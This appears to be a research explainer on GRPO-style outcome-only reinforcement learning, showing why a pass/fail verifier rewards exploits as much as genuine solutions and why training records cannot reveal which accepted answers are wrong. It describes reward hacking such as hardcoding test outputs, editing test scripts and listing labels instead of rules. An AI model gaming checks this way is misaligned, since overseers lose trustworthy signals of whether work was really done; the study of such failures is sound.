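# Rare genuine solutions and rare exploits under outcome-only group-relative training

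## How group-relative training works, and the different ways to pass a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts a task, the program accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers apply RLVR mainly to mathematics and programming, after the model has learned to write from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, a second model trained on human preferences scores each response. RLVR replaces that second model with a check, such as comparing the response with a known answer or running unit tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, traces the name to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1,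 a reasoning model from 2025.

Outcome-only group-relative training can turn a solution that a model finds once in a hundred attempts into its usual answer. It can do the same for a trick that passes the check without completing the task, since both start as rare accepted attempts and the same arithmetic applies to them.

### One training step

A training step begins with a task, given as a text prompt. The model writes several complete responses to it, including any reasoning before the final answer. Each response is called a rollout, and the rollouts for the same task in one step form a group. Rollouts differ because the model draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, and a small early difference can lead to a different method and answer. A checking program, called the verifier, then accepts or rejects each rollout. An accepted rollout gets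 a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. A reward that depends only on this verdict is called an outcome-only reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this type. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, for a total of 512, and a response could be tens of thousands of tokens long. For mathematics, the verifier compared the final answer with the known one, and for competition programming, it ran the submitted code on prepared test cases. The team put no constraint on the content of the reasoning because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Over the run, the model's average single-attempt accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A response also earned credit for placing its reasoning between two markers, whether or not the reasoning was sound, so the reward was not quite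 outcome-only.

A list of zeros and ones does not yet determine how strongly to adjust the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known method for this, compares each reward with the rest of its group. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper variant of an existing algorithm, with scores from a learned reward model where later work put a 0-or-1 verifier. The comparison yields a number called the group-relative advantage:

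Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts pass, then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Each passing rollout therefore gets the advantage √((G − k)/k), and each failing one gets −√(k/(G − k)).

For each token of a rollout, the training procedure computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that token more likely at that point, then multiplies this change by the rollout's advantage. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so training reinforces an accepted rollout's false starts and digressions along with its decisive idea, and it makes even the sound steps of a rejected rollout less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of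 the model. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the limit applies to the change in probability and does not reduce the advantage itself.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of integers and returns the largest sum of any non-empty, unbroken stretch of the list. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, the right result is 6. The verifier runs the function on ten test lists and accepts it if all ten results are right. The model is poor at this task, and only one of its 16 rollouts passes.

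For this group, μ is 1/16 and σ is about 0.24. The one passing response gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight of the 16 had passed, each pass would have received an advantage of 1. A passing response therefore gets nearly four times as much weight when it is the only one in its group as when half the group passes.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one group equals σ(*a* − *r*), where *a* is the average direction that favours the accepted rollouts and *r* is the average direction that favours the rejected ones. The multiplier σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.24 for a lone pass in 16. If *a* − *r* is the same size in both groups, the lone-pass group gives an update about half as large. The lone-pass group is special because a single response determines *a*.

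When all 16 rollouts fail, or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. A response that the model could write therefore has no influence on training until it appears in a group and passes. This makes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is accepted, important for rare solutions. Two well-known variants of GRPO handle these cases differently. Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ, so a lone pass would get 15/16 and each failure −1/16. DAPO discards groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail, and samples others.

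### Acceptance and correctness

Nothing so far depends on whether the program that passed does the intended task. To account for this, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses two yes/no functions of a task x and a response y. Acceptance, R(x, y), is 1 if the verifier accepts the response. Correctness, c(x, y), is 1 if the response does the intended task. Training computes R once for every rollout but never computes c, which depends on what the people who set the task wanted.

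R and c can disagree in either direction. A verifier that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", which gives R = 0 and c = 1. When R = 1 and c = 0, the response is an accepted error. Which direction is more common depends largely on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 7% to 14% of right ones. Unit tests tend instead to accept programs that fail on untested inputs. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection, so the longer set didn't measure c perfectly either.

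Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so its only possible mistakes are accepted errors. This allows a simple measure of the problem, the hacked share, which is the probability of an accepted error divided by the probability of acceptance. If a model solves the list task correctly in 6 attempts out of 1,000 and passes the tests with an incorrect solution in another 4, the verifier accepts 1% of its attempts and the hacked share is 40%.

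The assumption fits some programming tasks badly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) took 154 hard problems from a public coding benchmark and found nine they called ambiguous, mostly because the tests accept only one output although the problem statement allows several. For one of these, the expected output is arbitrary, so a programmer who solves the problem as stated has almost no chance of passing. On such tasks, getting around the tests may be the only reliable way to earn the reward.

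### Four ways to pass

The lone accepted program in the running example could have come about in several ways.

An accepted response may be a genuine solution, meaning that it uses a method that actually solves the intended task. For example, a program can find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list by going through the list once, keeping a running total, restarting the total whenever the earlier numbers would lower it, and recording the largest total so far. This method works for any list.

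A passing response may be a lucky guess, with a correct final answer that the reasoning did not produce. Suppose that, before the program, the text goes back and forth between two rules for restarting the total, then ends with one without giving a reason. That rule happens to be correct, and the finished program is identical to the genuine solution.

A program that passes may be an honest attempt that is still wrong. This one follows the right idea but sets the best total to zero at the start, so for a list of only negative numbers it returns 0 instead of the negative number closest to zero. It passes because none of the ten test lists contains only negative numbers.

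A passing response may instead use an exploit, a repeatable strategy for passing the verifier without doing the intended task. The program might return stored results for the ten test lists instead of computing totals, if the model has been able to read those lists. In some training environments, a response can also interfere with the testing procedure.

The honest but wrong program and the exploit are both errors that the check accepts, and Moya and colleagues call both hacks. But they would affect other tasks differently. The bug with the zero is specific to one program for one task, and a model that picks up the habit behind it still mostly writes working code. Storing the expected results works on every task whose tests the model can read, and the model doesn't need to understand any of those tasks to do it.

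Programs with honest errors can pass real tests. In experiments by Gabor and colleagues, coding agents worked in a folder where they could read and edit some tests, while the researchers kept others hidden. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted the 145 unambiguous problems using a 2025 model. Three of its programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test; two were legitimate attempts and one was a reward hack. Across all the agents, each legitimate program of this kind failed only one hidden test, either because it missed a special case or because it was correct but too slow. These counts are too small to give reliable rates, and the agents were finished products rather than models in training. Still, passing the visible tests and failing others is weak evidence of an exploit.

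All four responses have R = 1. Their correctness depends on the response and, for one of them, on what the task was meant to include:

| Way to pass | Accepted (R) | Correct (c), if the task is to deliver a working program | Correct (c), if the task also includes valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution with sound reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest wrong program | 1 | 0 | 0 |
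| Exploit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Hard cases

A program that stores answers can be a good solution, even though storing answers looks like an exploit. For example, a function might receive the number of a month and return how many days that month has in an ordinary year. Twelve stored answers cover every input the task allows, and many programmers would write the function that way. Gabor and colleagues define hardcoding as handling test cases without providing a general solution to the problem. By that definition, the ten stored totals are hardcoding and the twelve stored answers are not, because the list task allows infinitely many lists.

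Some programs fall between the two because they solve only part of the problem. In the same experiments, some agents wrote code that worked through small inputs exhaustively and returned a fixed value, such as 0, for all large ones. Claude Code produced heuristic solutions of this general kind on about a fifth of the unambiguous problems, and most of them failed even the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned behaviour short of reward hacking, but concede that one might prefer such a program as a best effort. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also has a separate category for heuristics, covering programs whose generality is uncertain but which show no evidence of being built around the tests. Under the functions R and c, such a program is an accepted error if it passes and is wrong on some permitted input. Whether to call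 it honest or an exploit depends on why the fixed value is there, which often cannot be determined from the code alone.

A response can tamper with the tests and also solve the task. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did this once when it changed the testing script but wrote a program that was also correct by the original script. Gabor and colleagues count the episode as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* would too, because it counts any edit to the test files, whatever the outcome, since the instructions to the agent forbid such edits. But if the intended task is a working program, the response has c = 1 and does not add to the hacked share. Rates of reward hacking based on acts therefore measure something different from rates of accepted errors, and either can be higher.

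The list of labels is an exploit that seems to contain nothing false. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the direction. If one eastbound train has a red car and one westbound train has a blue car, a fitting rule is that trains with a red car go east. Some responses instead stated that the first train goes east and the second goes west. Both statements are true, and a verifier that checks only whether the labels are correct accepts them. But the prompt asked for a rule, so c = 0, and the response is an exploit because listing the labels works on any task of this form. The same text would have been correct if the prompt had asked which way these two trains go, so c has to be a function of both the task and the response.

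The remaining case is a correct program preceded by wrong reasoning. Often the reasoning still leads to the program, because the model notices and corrects its error or because the error concerns something the program never uses. Such a response is not a lucky guess. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning traces that contain an error but reach the right final answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of them. One of these two questions asked how many of a set of values lie below 14, and the count was right even though the argument for it was invalid. Twenty-four traces cannot give a rate for training runs, but they are a reason not to treat every flawed trace as a guess.

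*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) divides right answers with flawed derivations more finely, using the output of a small model trained only on outcomes. In some, the error does not affect the answer. In others, the model applies an operation that happens to be allowed, without checking that it is. An unsound method can also give the right number because of the particular numbers in the problem. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the working breaks down and the correct expression then appears with no derivation. The model might have memorised the result rather than reached it by chance, but either way the stated reasoning did not produce it.

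For the list task, most users would not care whether the reasoning was sound. They asked for a function, and the code contains a method that works, however confused the text above it, so a lucky program is as good as a genuine one. The final answer to a mathematics problem is only a number, so any method has to be in the reasoning. A developer who wants only the number can set c = 1 whenever it is right, but one who is training a model to reason, and uses the number as a sign that the reasoning worked, has a stricter task in mind. Gupta and Joshi likewise hold that if the intended reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

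On multiple-choice tasks, a model can pass the check by reasoning or by guessing. Wang and colleagues suppose that it reasons its way to the answer with probability p and otherwise guesses, with probability g of being right. The verifier then accepts its answer with probability p + (1 − p)g. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) similarly divides passes by whether the reasoning is valid, and recommends adding wrong options as one way to reduce passes with invalid reasoning. Free-form answers also help, though less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues found that a model that answered "2" to every problem in a standard mathematics training set would be right 2.69% of the time.

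On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model might reason its way to the answer in one attempt out of ten and guess at random in the rest. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the verifier accepts 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of the rollouts. A group of 16 then has 5.2 passes on average, 1.6 from reasoning and 3.6 from guesses. The hacked share of these passes is zero if the intended task is only to pick the right option, but 69% if it includes valid reasoning.

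## The argument that a pass/fail reward cannot separate them

Suppose that the verifier accepts five of the 16 answers to that multiple-choice question, two that came from reasoning and three that were guesses. Each of the five gets an advantage of √(11/5), or about 1.48. The guesses get exactly as much as the reasoned answers. The argument that this happens on every task, and for exploits as well as guesses, has three premises:

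- A rollout's reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts it.
- A rollout's advantage depends only on the rewards in its group.
- The quality of a rollout can affect the update only through its advantage.

If all three hold, a passing exploit gets the same weight as a passing genuine solution whenever their groups have the same number of passes.

### Equal credit

The premise that an exploit and a genuine solution get the same reward when both pass is true by definition if the reward depends only on the outcome. Many training runs add a small reward for formatting, but an exploit can meet a formatting rule as easily as a genuine solution can. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on audio reasoning models, includes a formatting term in its description of the usual reward and still concludes that careful acoustic analysis gets the same reward as a lucky guess.

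The premise about the advantage follows from its formula, (rᵢ − μ)/σ, which depends only on the rollout's reward and the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The premise about quality needs more care, because the text of a rollout does enter the update. Leaving aside GRPO's limit on probability changes and its penalty for drifting, Wang and colleagues write the contribution of rollout i as

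Aᵢ × (1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(token t)

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in the rollout and π is the probability that the model gives each token at its place. The sum is a direction: it describes how to change the parameters so that this particular text becomes more likely. A program that keeps a running total and a program that returns stored results have different directions. But no term in the sum measures how good the text is. Only Aᵢ determines whether training moves along the direction or against it, and how hard it pushes. The two parts left out don't help either, since they depend only on how probable the tokens are under the current model and earlier copies of it.

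Dividing by Lᵢ does make the credit slightly unequal. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it gives shorter accepted responses larger updates. If the running-total response takes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the stored-results response takes 400, each token of the stored-results response gets five times as much weight. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, also drops this division, so every token gets the same weight and the longer response gets more in total. Neither rule measures quality, and the original one would favour a short exploit.

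In the list task, if the running-total program is the only one accepted in a group of 16, the rewards are one 1 and fifteen 0s, and its advantage is about 3.87. If the only accepted program is instead the exploit, which returns stored results for the ten test lists, the rewards are the same and so is the advantage. If both programs appear in one group and are the only ones accepted, each gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and the direction that favours accepted rollouts is the plain average of the two programs' directions.

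This holds for any formula that uses only the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick show that, for a given group, GRPO and Dr. GRPO update the model in the same direction and differ only in the multiplier, which is σ for GRPO and σ² for Dr. GRPO. Both multipliers depend only on the number of passes.

A genuine solution and an exploit that receive equal credit can still affect the model's later behaviour differently. Making stored results more likely on one task may make them more likely on many others or on hardly any, depending on what the model has learned to treat as similar. Over many tasks, a strategy that passes the verifier more often also receives more credit, whether or not its solutions are correct.

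*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes training a seven-billion-parameter model on logic problems, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. On the hard problems, right answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the reasoning paths frequently contained flawed or invalid steps. A model can therefore nearly double its score under such a reward without learning to reason soundly, though this result doesn't show that training made the reasoning worse.

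### Guesses and the size of the weight

Equal credit matters most where the model has a good chance of passing without doing the task. Wang and colleagues call the part of the learning signal that comes from such passes the spurious advantage. With p again as the probability of reasoning to the answer and g as the chance that a guess is right, the expected share of passes that come from reasoning is

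p / (p + (1 − p)g)

On a four-option question, guessing should produce about four passes in a group of 16. A group with a single pass has done worse than chance, but GRPO still gives that pass its largest possible weight, 3.87. This weight is useful when g, the probability of passing by guessing, is close to zero, because a rare pass then almost certainly comes from successful reasoning.

A model can sometimes guess the answer to a free-form mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from MATH-7.5K, a standard training set, by the form of the correct answer, leaving out problems whose answers they couldn't extract. They estimated g for each form by assuming that the model knows the form and picks an answer of that form at random. For example, an integer from −10 to 10 has 21 possible values, so g is 4.76%. They counted a form as bounded if g is at least 0.5%. By this rule,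 55.95% of the problems have bounded answers, with the proportion falling from 69.2% among the easiest problems to 45.9% among the hardest.

The figure of 55.95% overstates how common guessing is likely to be. It includes a category of integers from −100 to 100, which covers 22.99% of the problems and has 201 possible values. One in 201 is 0.4975%, which reaches the threshold only after rounding. Without this category, the bounded share would be about 33%. Averaged over the whole set, the estimated chance of a correct guess is about 1.5%. The paper also reports that a model choosing at random among the ten most common answers would be right 20.6% of the time. This cannot be correct, because the most common answer is right for only 2.69% of the problems. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, and choosing one of them at random would succeed about 2% of the time.

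If a problem's answer is an integer between −10 and 10 and the model cannot solve it, a group of 16 random guesses from that range has about a 54% chance of including at least one right answer. If the model reasons its way to the answer in one attempt out of a hundred and guesses in the rest, only about 17% of its passes come from reasoning.

There is some evidence that models mostly don't guess like this on mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a comparison in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both the answers and the reasoning in solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Mismatches between the two were extremely rare for every model tested. When models instead had to choose the better of two responses, they frequently picked the right one but gave a flawed critique. The judge may have missed some bad reasoning, and models have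 less reason to guess on problems they find manageable than on training problems they nearly always fail. Still, the result suggests that the number of possible answers is a poor guide to how often a model guesses among them.

Wang and colleagues propose a different weighting, SignBalance, to remove the spurious advantage. Each pass gets a weight of 1, however many others pass. Each failure gets −k/(G − k), where k is the number of passes and G is the group size, so the weights sum to zero. If only one rollout in a group of 16 passes, it gets 1 and each failure gets about −0.07. The multiplier on the group's update becomes k/G under Bay and Yearick's algebra.

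| Method | Weight of a lone pass that is genuine | Weight of a lone pass that is an exploit | Weight of each pass when 8 of 16 pass | Multiplier for a lone pass, relative to 8 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.87 | 3.87 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| SignBalance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

Reweighting changes how much a lone pass counts, whether or not the pass is genuine. SignBalance cuts the weight of both the exploit and the running-total program from 3.87 to 1. This is a reasonable trade on tasks where most lone passes are guesses, but when most are discoveries, it slows the learning that GRPO is good at.

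Wang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model with either SignBalance or GRPO. Over eight mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 36.61% with SignBalance and 34.24% with GRPO. On the four benchmarks with small answer sets, the averages were about 43.1% and 38.5%. On MATH-500, where guessing should matter least, SignBalance scored lower than GRPO, 53.6% against 56.6%. With a three-billion-parameter model and a somewhat different set of benchmarks, the overall gap shrank to about one percentage point.

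These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of guesses. DAPO keeps GRPO's count-dependent weights and changes several other parts of training, yet it averaged 42.8% on the same four benchmarks and matched or beat SignBalance on three of them. For each method, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the highest average on those same benchmarks. They did not measure how often the trained models guessed, and they acknowledge that they have not quantified any growth in reasoning ability.

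A developer who knows that a question has four options can estimate what proportion of passes are likely to be guesses, and could lower the weight of all passes on such questions. But this estimate comes from the form of the question, not from the reward, and it doesn't show which passes were reasoned answers.

### What the whole training record can reveal

The equal-credit argument covers a single update, but by the end of training a developer has a record of every task, response, verdict, and intermediate version of the model. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can be guaranteed to find accepted errors. The record includes the model's parameters, probabilities, gradients, and anything that can be computed from them, but its only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. The result therefore applies to methods that look for signs of exploits,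 such as unusually fast spread or an unusual direction of parameter change.

Their proofs rely on comparing different ways of labelling the responses as correct or incorrect. Since they assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, a labelling is compatible with the verifier if it marks every rejected response as incorrect. It can mark accepted responses either way. Consider one task with three possible responses, where the verifier accepts A and B and rejects Z. Four labellings are compatible with these verdicts:

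| Labelling | A | B | Z | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Only A correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Only B correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Neither correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | A and B |

*Detection* means finding out whether there are any accepted errors. Suppose two training runs start from the same model and use the same random draws, but A and B are both correct in one run and only A is correct in the other. At the first step, both runs select the same task and sample the same responses. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, because its verdicts don't depend on correctness. The advantages and the update are therefore the same, so both runs have the same model at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two records are identical.

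A monitor that computes an alarm from the record must then give the same result for both runs. If it raises the alarm, it is wrong about the run in which everything accepted is correct, and if it doesn't, it misses the errors in the other run. Adding randomness doesn't help. Over many such pairs of runs, a monitor that raises the alarm for 90% of the runs with errors also raises it for 90% of the runs without them.

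*Identification* means finding which accepted responses are errors. Suppose the developer already knows that exactly one of A and B is correct. By the same step-by-step argument, the records are identical whether only A is correct or only B is. If a monitor using only these records labels A correct with probability 0.8, it is wrong about A 20% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

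Reducing errors might be possible without identifying them, so Moya and colleagues also consider *selective control*. A controller adds a correction to each training update to make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. Suppose the model writes A in 0.6% of its attempts and B in 0.4%, and only one of them is correct. The controller has to lower the probability of the wrong one without lowering that of the correct one. It receives the same record whichever is correct, so it makes the same correction, and no single correction works in both cases. Raising A to 0.7% and lowering B to 0.3% succeeds if A is correct, but if B is correct, it makes the error more common and the solution rarer. Lowering both would reduce the errors but also make the correct response less likely.

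The target here is the probability of an accepted error, not the hacked share, because the share can fall while accepted errors become more common. If correct responses rose from 0.6% to 6% and accepted errors from 0.4% to 1%, the hacked share would drop from 40% to about 14%, even though the model would produce accepted errors two and a half times as often.

Penalties that keep a model close to an earlier copy of itself have the same limit. The usual one is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of two models differ. A small divergence restricts how much the probability of an accepted error can change. For instance, a divergence of 0.02 allows it to rise from 0.4% to about 2.2% at most. But the penalty doesn't affect whether that probability rises or falls, and it can even increase errors. Moya and colleagues describe a related penalty on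 changes in the relative probability of two accepted responses, one correct and one incorrect. If the model has come to prefer the correct response by 80 to 20 and the earlier copy was split evenly, this penalty pulls the model back towards an even split, which increases errors.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves an older theorem in a similar way, for an agent whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones. In one example, a household robot gets the highest possible reward reading in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect that the reading is false and bake cakes instead, but its observations fit equally well with a world in which the cake reward is false and the shower reward is real. For any true rewards between 0 and 1, replacing each reward r with 1 − r and adjusting the corruption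 to match leaves every observation unchanged. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case loss, compared with the best policy for the world it is in, is therefore at least half of the largest worst-case loss that any policy can have.

In that theorem, any observed reward might be false. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier makes mistakes only when it accepts a response, and they show that the problem remains even then.

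### How much depends on the assumptions

All three of Moya and colleagues' results assume that the verifier stays the same throughout training, but a developer might add tests along the way. Suppose the ten lists in the running example gain an eleventh that contains only negative numbers. The program that starts its best total at zero, which used to pass, now fails. If the verifier never rejects a correct program, this failure rules out every labelling in which that program is correct. So changing the verifier can reveal errors it previously accepted, but only because the new test contains information that the old ones lacked. For programs that pass all eleven tests, the labels can still be swapped.

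The limits hold even without the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response. Dropping it means that some rejected responses might be correct too, which adds compatible labellings but doesn't rule out the pairs used in the proofs. The change mainly complicates remedies. As Moya and colleagues note, a correction could make accepted errors rarer and still reduce overall correctness, if correct responses that the verifier rejects become rarer fast enough.

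The assumption most open to challenge is that a method must work under every labelling the verifier permits. One such labelling marks the running-total program as wrong and the program with ten stored results as right, which nobody who has read the task would take seriously. A method could fail under absurd labellings like this one and still work well on every task that anyone cares about. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply that every monitor fails on every task, and that knowledge of the task can exclude the labellings on which the proofs depend.

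However, a version of the argument holds even if no guarantee is required. Suppose a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that A is correct and B is an error, rather than the reverse. The training record is equally likely in both cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, which is 1, so the odds after training are still 9 to 1. The developer may well be right about A, and acting on those odds might give good results on average, but the verdicts provide no reason to be more confident than before training.

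This calculation takes the initial model as given, but a developer might treat that model's habits as evidence of which method is right. If capable models tend to use right methods more often than wrong ones, then this model's writing A more often than B counts in A's favour. That assumption may be sensible for many tasks, but the evidence for it has to come from tasks where someone knows the right answer. It also helps least with a rare genuine solution, which the model seldom writes at first.

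Excluding some labellings does not guarantee success either. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that know that certain situations are free of corruption and that the number of corrupted ones is limited. Even with these and other simplifying assumptions, these agents can do almost as badly as possible. Agents do better with richer data that lets them learn about the reward in one situation while they are in another. For example, an agent can then check the shower reading from outside the shower. For language models, Moya and colleagues turn to audits, which reveal whether particular accepted responses are correct.

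### Judging the text itself

One objection to the claim that the training record cannot reveal the exploit is that the record includes the full text of every response. Anyone who can program could read the two accepted programs and see that one is a list of stored results.

The proofs cover this reader, who counts as a monitor. Given the same record, the reader calls the running-total program correct and the stored results an exploit. This judgement is right under the actual labelling and would be wrong if the labels were swapped. Moya and colleagues' result rules out a guarantee of being right based on the record alone, but a reader can still be right. This reader also draws on an understanding of the task, which asks for a function that works on any list of integers, and knows that ten stored results cannot provide one.

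A reader who has the task and the two programs will reach the same judgement about which program really solves the task, with or without the verdicts. Given only the verdicts for programs labelled A and B, the reader couldn't make that judgement. The verdicts save the reader some work by narrowing thousands of responses down to the few that passed, but they don't help tell those few apart.

The reader can also be a model. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a method in which a judge model ranks all the accepted solutions to a geometry problem by their reasoning. The judge is instructed to look for leaps, contradictions and missing justification, and to give equal ranks to solutions that are equally correct and argue in much the same way. The ranking contributes to the reward, so two solutions with the same right answer can earn different amounts, which is impossible under an outcome-only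 reward. The difference comes from what the judge model has already learned about valid arguments in geometry.

The model in training might serve as its own reader. Its parameters are part of the record, and a model that has learned from a large amount of code can probably recognise a table of stored results when asked about one. *AudioRSI* raises this possibility for audio models and considers whether a model can supervise its own reasoning and whether that supervision can improve as the model does. If so, the knowledge needed to tell an exploit from a solution may be present throughout training, but an outcome-only reward makes no use of it. The model acquired that knowledge earlier, from text that included explanations of what makes a program correct.

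What a reader can detect depends on the text available. In the running example, the lucky program is identical to the genuine one, so a reader would need the text that came before the code to tell them apart. Readers also make mistakes. If a judge replaces the verifier and training rewards whatever the judge approves, the equal-credit argument applies to the judge too.

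## How rare successes become reliable: pass@k and pass@1

Training gives a genuine solution and an exploit the same credit when both pass, but a response first has to appear in a group. How often one does depends on pass@1, the probability p that a single attempt passes. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If only one solution to a task passes and the model writes it in 1% of attempts, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%. A group of 16 attempts has only about a 15% chance of containing the solution, so most visits to the task produce no update. But training usually returns to each task. Over 20 visits, the model makes 320 attempts and has about a 96% chance of writing the solution at least once, provided that training on other tasks doesn't change the 1% rate in the meantime.

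If training then raises p to 95%, pass@1 nearly matches the earlier pass@256. This is called sharpening, because the model becomes likely to write something it could already write. Pass@256 hardly changes because it was already high.

Benchmarks average pass@k over many tasks, and the average can move differently for small and large k. Suppose that a model improves on one task and loses its rare solution to another:

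| | p on task A | p on task B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 256.

### Success amplification

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that an idealised form of GRPO raises the probability of acceptance. His analysis divides training into rounds. Each round computes GRPO's usual advantages from the current success probability p on a task, then finds the policy that maximises expected advantage minus a KL penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the starting model.

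The best policy multiplies the starting probability of every accepted response by one factor and that of every rejected response by a smaller one. In terms of odds, meaning the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, the result is

new odds = starting odds × exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p))))

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the odds after each round exceed the starting odds, and so do the odds at any point where the process settles. Mroueh calls this success amplification. It requires a starting probability above zero, since multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

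The size of the gain depends heavily on β. With β = 5, the formula raises a solution's probability from 1% to 7% after one round, and the probability then swings up and down until it settles at about 3.1%. With β = 1 and the same starting point, the probability passes 99% in the first round. Mroueh proves convergence only for starting points close enough to a suitable fixed point, and shows a case with β = 5 and a start of 0.1% in which the probability keeps jumping instead of settling.

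The proof leaves out GRPO's limit on probability changes and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum among all possible policies. The second assumption lets the model change its behaviour on one task without affecting any other, which a real network cannot do. The proof also uses the true success probability, whereas real training estimates it from a finite group. When the true probability is 1%, the formula gives a pass a weight of about 10 in every round, but 85% of real groups of 16 contain no pass.

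Mroueh also trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, grade-school math word problems, in groups of 16. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions, with 50 attempts at each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. Among the few questions he tracked individually, success rates that started at zero barely changed. Success rates over the whole test set approached the formula's predictions but levelled off before reaching them, which he attributes to computational and statistical errors. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size.

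### Base models catch up with more attempts

Training can make a model's rare solutions more common, but it may also give the model solutions it could not have found before. To test this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after training. If the untrained model catches up with the trained one when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large, it could already solve the same problems, and training mainly made the solutions easier to find.

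For mathematics, they started from base models, which have learned to write from text but have had no further training. These were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They mainly compared these with publicly released versions of the same models that had been trained using GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition.

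With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better than the base models. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model could solve about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although most of the models in those comparisons had some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

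Yue and colleagues also followed one of their own training runs, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They then compared six training algorithms by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On test problems similar to the training ones, the difference was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. So these runs made many successes more common but were far from making every rare success reliable.

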